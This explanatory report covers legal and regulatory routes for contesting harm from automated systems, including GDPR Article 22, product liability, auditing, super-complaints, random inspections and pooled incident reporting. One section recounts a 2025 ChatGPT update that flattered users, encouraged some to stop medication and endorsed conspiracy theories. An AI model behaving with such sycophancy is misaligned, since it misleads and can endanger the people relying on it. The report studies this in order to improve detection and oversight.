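Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

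Companies could once avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the computer's answer. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal how it weighted her data. It argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the woman could not get a full answer from either.

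The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A company that produces scores can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a different organisation makes the final decision.

The ruling strengthens the applicant's position. Her rank meant that no human read her application, so she can argue that the ranking decided her case. The 40 people whose applications the recruiter read would have a weaker argument. AlgoSoc makes a similar distinction for fraud detection, where Article 22 usually does not apply if officials investigate each person the software flags. The same hiring tool might therefore make automated decisions about 860 applicants and only assist a human with the other 40.

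If she is right, she does not have to wait for the AI Act. The firm would already owe her notice, and she could ask for a person to review her application and use her right of access to her personal data to ask how the tool had handled it. But she would have to prove all this against a firm that says its recruiter was in charge.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate reform of data protection law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would have turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a more permissive rule. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change. Governments were still negotiating in late May 2026, when the Council presidency circulated a further revision, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament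 and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). At that point, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still stood.

### Compensation

An applicant who proves a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation for the harm it caused, including distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that she must prove damage as well as the breach. She could also sue for age discrimination. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, European equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none, but she would still have to find those facts.

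A proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have made claims for harm caused by AI easier to bring. It would have given people access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective AI system even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected applicant could not claim compensation under it.

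It offers much more to someone like a man with diabetes whose AI-based app recommends far too much insulin. He must in principle prove that the app was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
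- The court must presume that the app was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the app was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court must then presume it.

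The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but these rules still shift much of the difficulty of explaining an opaque system from the injured person to the company that built it. They also let a regulator's work help a private claim, since an authority's finding that safety rules were breached may give the man the proof of defect he needs.

The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the weaker 1985 directive still covers older ones. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects it introduces through later software updates. This matters for AI systems, which may change many times after their first sale.

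### Who can sue in American states

For each new AI law, American legislatures must decide whether to let people sue or leave enforcement to officials. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets anyone injured by a violation sue. It covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet people's social needs. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must also provide regular reminders to take a break.

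Colorado, by contrast, gave only its attorney general the power to enforce its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and focuses on notice, explanations and human review. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, so a Coloradan who does not receive an explanation cannot sue for one under it.

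Neither AI law has been in force long enough to show which approach works better, but older laws in Illinois and Texas allow a comparison. Both restrict the collection of biometric data such as face scans, and only the Illinois law lets people sue.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What an affected person can claim |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots | An injured person | A court order, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees |
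| Colorado, automated decisions | Attorney general | No claim under this law |
| Illinois, biometric data | An affected person | A court order, $1,000 or $5,000 (more if actual damages are higher), and legal fees |
| Texas, biometric data | Attorney general | No claim under this law |

Facebook users in Illinois sued over the company's face recognition in 2015 and eventually obtained a $650 million settlement. Texas did not bring its first case under its own law until 2022, more than a decade after passing it, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. The $1.4 billion it secured went to the state, while Illinois users who filed claims received roughly $400 each. The comparison supports the view that a law may go unused if only an official can invoke it, but it does not show that private lawsuits always recover more.

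### Cost, consistency and private settlements

Honouring personal rights costs money. If all 860 applicants whose files went unread asked the insurance firm for a 15-minute human review, the reviews would take 215 hours, or 21.5 hours if one in ten asked. Supporters reply that challenges also save money. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that disputing a single decision can uncover an error that affects many people. This is plausible if the firm looks for the cause of each mistake, but if it only corrects individual files, it will pay for the reviews and learn little.

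Damages can also grow out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the state's biometric privacy law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award of damages for repeated scans. Lawmakers can correct such results without abolishing the right to sue, though in this case they acted 16 years after passing the law.

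Rights that people must invoke themselves will favour those with time, confidence and money. Some of that unfairness comes from how the rights are designed. BEUC wants deployers to send explanations without waiting for a request, which would help people who would never have asked.

Different courts may also reach different conclusions about the same tool, leaving companies unsure what the law requires. European law partly remedies this by letting national courts refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice, whose answer then applies throughout the Union. The SCHUFA ruling came from such a referral, in the case of a woman who had been refused a loan, but it took more than two years.

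A company can also pay a complainant to drop the complaint, which may cost less than fixing the fault. The complainant may reasonably accept, and a confidentiality clause can prevent others from learning about the fault. Court remedies also generally concern individuals rather than groups or society, according to Verfassungsblog, a German forum for debate on constitutional law.

The usual proposal is to let affected people act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, which would let people challenge the tool itself instead of one person's result. European law partly allows this. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to use the EU's procedure for collective lawsuits against breaches of the AI Act. But the procedure protects consumers, and a job applicant may not count as one.

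Settlements can also change a system when the people suing want more than money. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the face recognition company Clearview AI under the Illinois law, and in 2022 it agreed to stop offering its database of faces to most private companies nationwide. Those groups could afford to refuse a payment and hold out for a change in the company's conduct, which few individual applicants could do.

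## The case for independent auditors and for complaints that trigger inspections

Groups, rather than lone individuals or a regulator, made Clearview AI change its business. Some people would build on such cases by giving much of the checking to outsiders such as researchers, journalists, unions and consumer groups. Others would leave inspection to public authorities but let complaints decide where many of the inspectors go. Both camps reject a plain choice between affected people and regulators, because an authority with the power to open a company's files may have no reason to look, even when an applicant who lacks that power suspects a fault.

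### What outsiders find

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. NIST, the US standards institute, had been testing face recognition programs for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it measured them in 2019, it found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as the faces of white men.

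In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite this episode as a failure of official testing that outsiders helped to correct. They object that most AI audit laws and proposals rely on companies to conduct or commission their own audits. A company's own auditors tend to check what regulators and customers care about. The maker of a policing tool, for example, will put the police officers who use it ahead of the people they stop.

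An audit compares a system's behaviour with a stated expectation. An outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and does not have to act on the results. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for one type of assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

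Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields such as finance, health care, food safety and environmental protection to find out what makes an audit work.

| Design question | Experience in other industries | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems to audit | Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections | A national system for reporting incidents, to point auditors towards systems with repeated complaints |
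| What to ask | Loose guidance on climate reporting led some companies to publish detailed figures and others nothing | Precise questions tied to existing law, such as whether an advertising system breaks the Fair Housing Act |
| What the auditor may see | Every scheme gave auditors some confidential information | Controlled access for vetted auditors |
| Who is competent | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about the rules 60% of the time, and training with peer review improved consistency | Training, common standards and accreditation, open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics |
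| What happens afterwards | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but not in others | A register of audit reports, available at least in summary |

The survey is selective, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, and a measure that worked in one industry may depend on other measures that came with it. For instance, full access to a hiring tool's test data may achieve little if the auditor fears losing the vendor as a client.

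### Who picks and pays the auditor

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and did not want to lose such a lucrative client. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies.

Raji and colleagues collected evidence of the same problem outside accounting. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firms did. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or a central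 fund to pay them.

Legislators have mostly let companies choose their own auditors. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the employer or vendor can select and pay the auditor. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age, so a tool that marks down applicants over 50 could pass. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits by firms they choose. It prohibits fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. It also requires an auditor to leave after ten consecutive years. The evidence on rotation is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but may need months to understand the company's data.

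Somebody also has to check the auditors. Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board like the one for accountants, with power to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. They cite research finding that audit firms the accounting board could inspect did better work than firms it could not inspect, most of which were foreign. Such a system is expensive. One study they cite found that American public companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting rules that followed Enron, and a small maker of hiring software could not afford anything similar.

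Journalists and campaign groups don't take the audited company's money, but they depend on subscribers, members or donors and choose subjects that interest them. Face recognition, for example, attracts many more investigators than software for ranking accounts clerks. Investigators also face some legal risk, since companies have threatened legal action to stop research on their systems. Even a flawless audit changes nothing if the company ignores it, so outsiders still need the backing of a court or regulator.

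### Groups that act for people who cannot

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, provided that it has public-interest aims and is active in data protection. The organisation can complain to an authority, challenge the authority's decision in court or sue the company. It can also claim compensation for the person if national law allows. The rejected applicant could hand her case to a digital rights group, which would write the legal arguments and deal with the insurance firm.

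A person must suspect that she has a case before she can authorise an organisation to act for her. Article 80 of the GDPR therefore also lets member states allow organisations to act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a lawsuit that the German consumer federation had brought against Facebook's parent company, that an organisation acting under such national rules need not first identify a particular person whose rights the company has breached. This suits AI systems because a group could challenge a ranking tool based on an audit even if no applicant knew that the tool had scored her. But member states can choose whether to allow this, so the protection differs from country to country.

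The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which now covers the AI Act, goes further for consumers. Every member state must let approved organisations ask a court, on consumers' behalf, to stop an illegal practice or order redress, such as refunds or compensation. To get a practice stopped, the organisation need not prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. Once it has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain, it can ask the court to order the company to disclose more. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in.

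This procedure could help an insurance customer if an AI system had set their premium unlawfully high. Article 80 is the better route for the job applicant, who may not count as a consumer.

The people a group acts for usually cannot vote its leaders out, and a competitor could fund a lawsuit to damage a rival. The directive addresses the risk from competitors by requiring organisations that sue across borders to be independent of businesses with an interest in the case and to publish their funding sources. It does little about the groups' shortage of money. A group that can afford only one case a year against an AI company has to turn away nearly everyone who asks for help, which is a reason for a public authority to do the expensive part of the inquiry.

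### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual terms for the two ways of finding problems come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a political science paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and it steps in when they object. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, and that critics were wrong to think it had neglected oversight.

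The distinction also applies to a regulator that supervises companies. A patrol is a routine inspection, and an alarm is a complaint that prompts an inspection.

Routine inspections can cover only a small sample of companies, and inspectors spend much of their time on companies that have done nothing wrong. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that American workplace safety authorities inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. At that rate, an average workplace would wait more than a century between inspections.

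Relying on complaints costs the regulator less because other people watch for harm, but it works only if somebody notices the harm and dares to report it. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied complaints to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In an earlier draft, they found that more dangerous workplaces generally produced more complaints, as a regulator would hope. But the pattern reversed at workplaces with larger shares of Hispanic workers, who probably face greater obstacles to complaining.

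Grittner and Johnson then looked at counties that joined Secure Communities, a federal programme that used local arrests to find people for deportation. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, safety complaints fell substantially and injuries rose. They conclude that employers probably took less care once workers became less willing to complain. When people don't complain, conditions can therefore get worse as well as stay hidden. A job applicant who hopes to apply to the same insurance firm next year also has a reason not to complain.

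### A third seat at the table

Regulators who deal with the same companies for years may lose interest in complaints about them. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that the conditions that make regulation work well also create this danger. They start with political scientist John Scholz's example of an agency that wants a factory to emit less sulphur. The agency can be flexible about technical breaches or insist on every rule, and the firm can make a real effort or evade its duties.

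| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes a real effort | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. If each follows its short-term interest, the result is 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

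They can escape this trap if they expect to meet again. Each side can then cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate when it doesn't, which makes the later penalty for cheating larger than the immediate gain. But an inspector who deals with the same firm for years also has more opportunity to befriend its staff or take bribes. The traditional precautions, rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, also make cooperation harder.

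Ayres and Braithwaite would instead add a public-interest group to the relationship, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would have three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator sees;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

A regulator that wanted to go easy on a company would know that the group could see the evidence and bring the case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is a union safety representative who accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can start enforcement action if the inspector unreasonably declines to. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had made reforms in this direction.

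In AI supervision, a third party at the table would matter most when the AI Office holds its "structured dialogue" with a company and considers accepting promises instead of imposing a penalty. Before the deal was final, a civil rights group could object that a promise to test a hiring tool for bias by sex does nothing for older applicants.

A company might win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the seat should always be open to competition. Rival groups could apply for it, members could vote out a representative who had grown too close to the company, and all of them would have enough information to spot a bad deal. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the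 general welfare better. A union at the insurance firm, for example, might prefer vacancies to go to its existing members and take little interest in outside applicants who were rejected.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that most such groups will have private interests but think they can still be useful. They suggest that flour millers might be the best-informed opponents of a cosy arrangement on wheat prices. A harder problem for AI is that, by their own account, tripartism fails where the weaker party has neither a power base nor information. Rejected applicants don't know one another and have no organisation. An existing civil rights group would have to represent them, probably with public money to hire engineers.

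Confidentiality would also be an obstacle. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of the group to see what the regulator sees, but no AI company would willingly show its source code to thousands of people. Limiting access to a few vetted experts would protect the code, but it would make it harder for ordinary members to notice that their representatives had become too lenient. The case for tripartism is also mainly theoretical. The sulphur game explains how a third party could prevent capture, but it doesn't show that this has happened in practice.

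### Complaints that an authority must answer

British law gives some organisations a more modest power, the super-complaint. The organisation presents evidence of a problem affecting many people, and the regulator must respond by a deadline.

The consumer group Which? used this procedure in September 2025 to complain to the Financial Conduct Authority about home and travel insurance. The regulator first responded that it had already identified problems in the market and was overseeing changes (Simms, 2025, *FCA claims it is already overseeing changes following Which? super-complaint*). Twelve weeks later it publicly committed to more work on claims handling and on customers' understanding of their cover (Kenning, 2025, *FCA commits to expanded work in response to Which? super-complaint*). This commitment does not yet require any insurer to change its practices.

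The procedure now extends to online safety. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* took effect on 31 December 2025 and apply to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to *Online safety super-complaints* (2026), Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible and then usually answers an admissible complaint within 90 days. Only organisations can use the procedure. Ofcom collects individuals' complaints to identify trends but has no power to investigate each one, so a person may be able to get a substantive reply only through an organisation.

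An eligible organisation must represent users or the public, act independently of the companies and regularly contribute expertise to public debate about online safety. When Ofcom consulted on its guidance, most of the argument was about these tests. Which? (2025) called Ofcom's reading of the rules overly restrictive, giving the example of a charity for older people that discovers a harmful practice but has never published anything on online safety. Ofcom replied in its *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) that such an organisation must still meet every test, although it could raise the problem informally. Money from a regulated company doesn't disqualify a group if its governance keeps it independent. Ofcom can pause the 90 days while it waits for further information, which weakens the deadline.

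The online safety procedure covers internet services, so it would not apply to a ranking tool that an employer uses internally. The EU AI Act has no equivalent procedure for groups. A market surveillance authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for telling the complainant whether it will inspect. By contrast, the AI Office has up to four months to answer when a national authority asks it to act. Giving approved groups a similar right would be a small change to the law. The authority could still refuse to inspect the hiring tool, but it would have to say so publicly and give reasons that the group could dispute.

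### Random inspections alongside complaints

An authority that inspected only in response to complaints would never visit the places where people stay silent. Choosing some inspections at random would reach some of them. Suppose that 2,000 employers use hiring software, that 100 of them use it illegally, and that the authority can inspect 50 a year. Fifty random inspections would catch two or three offenders. If people complain about 100 employers, 20 of them offenders, then 50 inspections among those employers would catch about ten. But an authority that relied only on complaints would never inspect the other 80 offenders.

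If the authority kept ten of its visits for randomly chosen employers that nobody had complained about, it would catch about eight offenders through complaints and, in most years, none or one through random visits. It would therefore find one or two fewer offenders a year. But no employer could assume that a lack of complaints would keep inspectors away, and the authority would gradually learn which faults complaints miss.

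The best-known evidence that such inspections help comes from workplace safety in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not inspected. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart and, where there was a choice, was the closest in size.

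Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims because inspected firms often start keeping fuller safety records, which can look like a rise in accidents. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could have been as small as 2%. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business. Levine testified to Congress (2012) that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

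Levine described the research as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but the US Department of Labor's review rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the workplaces, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves instead of using those that were not drawn.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which they could identify both the workplaces randomly selected for inspection and those not selected. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Among 13,251 workplaces, being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and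 nearly a quarter of those not selected were inspected within three years, so the 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

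Together these studies are good evidence that inspections can prevent harm even when no complaint prompted them. They do not show that random inspections work better than complaint-led ones, because neither study compared the two. The Californian study also did not measure whether the threat of a random visit makes other employers more careful, which is one of the main reasons for random inspections.

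An AI regulator can learn little from the percentages about what to expect. A safety inspector can see an unguarded blade, and an injured worker files a claim that researchers can count. Applicants don't file claims for interviews they never got, so an authority could inspect hiring tools for a decade without knowing whether unfair rejections had fallen by 9% or at all. It would first need to measure harm, for example by comparing how often equally qualified older and younger applicants are shortlisted.

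To choose inspections at random, an authority also needs a list to choose from. The AI Act will require providers to register high-risk hiring tools in an EU database, but private employers that use the tools will not have to register. Inspectors could therefore select tools at random more easily than they could select employers. Inspecting a tool could also protect more people than inspecting a factory, because correcting the tool protects applicants wherever employers use it. An authority that tested 20 out of 200 registered tools each year would reach each one about once a decade, far more often than safety inspectors reach an American workplace. These tests would miss faults that arise only from the way a particular employer sets up a tool, so the authority would still depend heavily on complaints to find those.

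## Who notices harm first

Inspectors who rely on complaints hear only about faults that somebody has noticed. Users, companies and regulators each notice some faults early and miss others. A faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a well-documented example.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them to win their approval. Users soon posted examples online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault affecting one user in a thousand would have reached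 half a million people.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and conversations between the model and its own experts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It trusted the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

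The trial was a poor check because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way to train the model, and it believes this helped cause the problem. Users' approval therefore both pushed the model towards flattery and made the flattery look like an improvement. The technology news site The Decoder reports that people who tried this version came back to ChatGPT more often, and that managers approved the version although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

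OpenAI spent the weekend after the release studying early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A regulator could not easily have acted that fast. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report an ordinary serious incident, so even a report filed on time could have arrived after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

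There were earlier signs of trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored in April also had problems with sycophancy. Users and the company quickly noticed the sudden change for the worse, but the milder sycophancy was easier to overlook.

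### Faults that are harder to share

Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the April fault got attention partly because it suited social media. It affected all kinds of users, and screenshots of the absurd flattery could be funny or alarming. Likes and reposts then showed OpenAI how many people had the same complaint.

Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that seemed to have developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered some of these stories, but readers could take each one as an isolated case. Dai and colleagues saw no equally decisive public response from OpenAI, though they accept that this problem was harder to fix because no single update had caused it.

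A biased hiring tool would be even harder to expose through screenshots. Even a thousand rejection emails would look the same whether or not the tool treated older applicants fairly.

Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in posts that never went viral. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and the rise began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

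They then fed the posts in date order into a monitoring program, which raises an alert when a topic becomes clearly more common than before. The program would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before both the sycophantic update and the first press report they could find of psychosis linked to ChatGPT.

This result depends heavily on hindsight. The researchers chose to track therapy because they already knew it had become important. An alert about users' gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at a similar time, and nobody would have had much reason to act on it. When the researchers tracked therapy using topic definitions learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, the program never raised an alert. Reddit's users are also younger, whiter, better educated and more often male than the general public.

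About a fifth of these posts about therapy described how ChatGPT had helped the writer, so such a post is not necessarily a report of harm. An alert in October 2024 would have been a good reason to study the matter, but not to withdraw the model.

### What companies can see

Many people would leave detecting harm to companies because companies hold the usage records. OpenAI can count conversations to find out how many people use ChatGPT for therapy, rather than guessing from Reddit. It also knows which version of the model each person used and when that version changed. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this kind of work. Clio groups similar conversations from a large batch, and Anthropic's model Claude labels each group, which can reveal uses nobody at the company had thought to look for.

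Company monitoring also does not rely on reports from users, who may not realise that anything is wrong. The company can also act on what it finds, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing its update three days after completing the release.

Usage records show how common something is, but not how much it matters. In September 2025, OpenAI's economics team reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. A month earlier, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users had complained on Reddit. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints in the week after the change, or 30.5%, came from people who had some emotional involvement with ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Even so, a company that ranked problems by their share of messages would have ranked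 this one low.

The main objection is that companies choose what to act on. OpenAI's experts had noticed something wrong before the April release, but the company gave more weight to figures showing users were happy. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had been closely tracking personal and mental health uses of ChatGPT for about a year. Outsiders could not check what it had found or whether it should have acted sooner.

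OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its mistake. It also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. But that promise is voluntary, and the company could later change or drop it.

Companies also know much less about people who never use their products. OpenAI can read what a man types to ChatGPT, but it can't see what his wife notices at home. The maker of a hiring tool may never learn that the applicant ranked 310th was qualified for the job. These are good reasons to have a source of information outside the company, but not to stop companies from monitoring their own systems.

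### Reports, pooling and action

Regulators usually know least at the start because they have no conversations to search, and a single complaint is little evidence of how a system treats everyone else.

A regulator can use public databases of AI incidents to learn what kinds of things go wrong, but not to work out how often one particular hiring tool fails or whom it fails most. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories from around the world. Both mostly record separate events involving many different systems. One entry, for example, reports that police in New Orleans used banned face recognition software.

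Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a more focused method called aggregated individual reporting, which has three parts:

- People affected by one particular system report their own experiences of it.
- Whoever runs the scheme pools the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
- Certain patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version.

Many complaint systems handle individual complaints but don't look for patterns across them. A company may answer 500 complaints one by one without noticing that 300 describe the same fault. Deciding in advance what counts as a worrying pattern makes it harder to explain one away later.

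The scheme's usefulness depends on who runs it.

| Who runs the scheme | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | It can change the system immediately | It can ignore the results or keep them secret |
| The deployer | A hospital collects doctors' reports about software that writes medical notes | It can change how staff use the software and put pressure on the provider | It cannot repair the product itself |
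| An outside body | A regulator or charity collects reports from loan applicants | It can investigate, sue or publish | It knows little beyond what the reports contain |

Dai and colleagues know of no widely used public scheme with all three parts for an AI system. Some narrower projects have come close. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its system as a result.

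FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' data about their pay, achieved more. Drivers used its figures to organise, and the data also influenced legislation. In both projects, people already suspected a problem, and pooled data made it harder for a company to dismiss their experiences as isolated cases. But outside schemes often depend on grants, and some close when the money runs out.

### A test for unequal harm

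Suppose a regulator runs such a scheme for a hiring tool, and people over 50 send in 35% of the reports. Whether that is worrying depends on what share of applicants were over 50. It is the expected share of reports if they made up 35% of applicants, but 1.75 times the expected share if they made up 20%.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The number of reports from a group depends on how many people are in it, how often the system harms them, and how many reports the group sends for each case of harm. Dividing a group's share of reports by its share of the population removes the effect of its size, which leaves:

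over-representation in reports = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is how often the system harms the group compared with the average for everyone. Relative readiness is how many reports the group sends per case of harm, compared with the same average. The regulator knows how over-represented the group is in reports and wants to know the relative risk, so it has to assume a value for relative readiness.

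If people over 50 are at most 1.25 times as ready to report harm as the average applicant, the tool must be harming them at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If they might be twice as ready to report, that lower limit falls to 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875. Their risk could then be below average, so the reports would not show that the tool harms them more. The regulator would reach different conclusions from the same reports only because of what it assumed about how readily people over 50 report harm.

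The regulator will want to check the figures whenever a report arrives, so that it can act early. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The most successful of the three versions that Dai and colleagues tried avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

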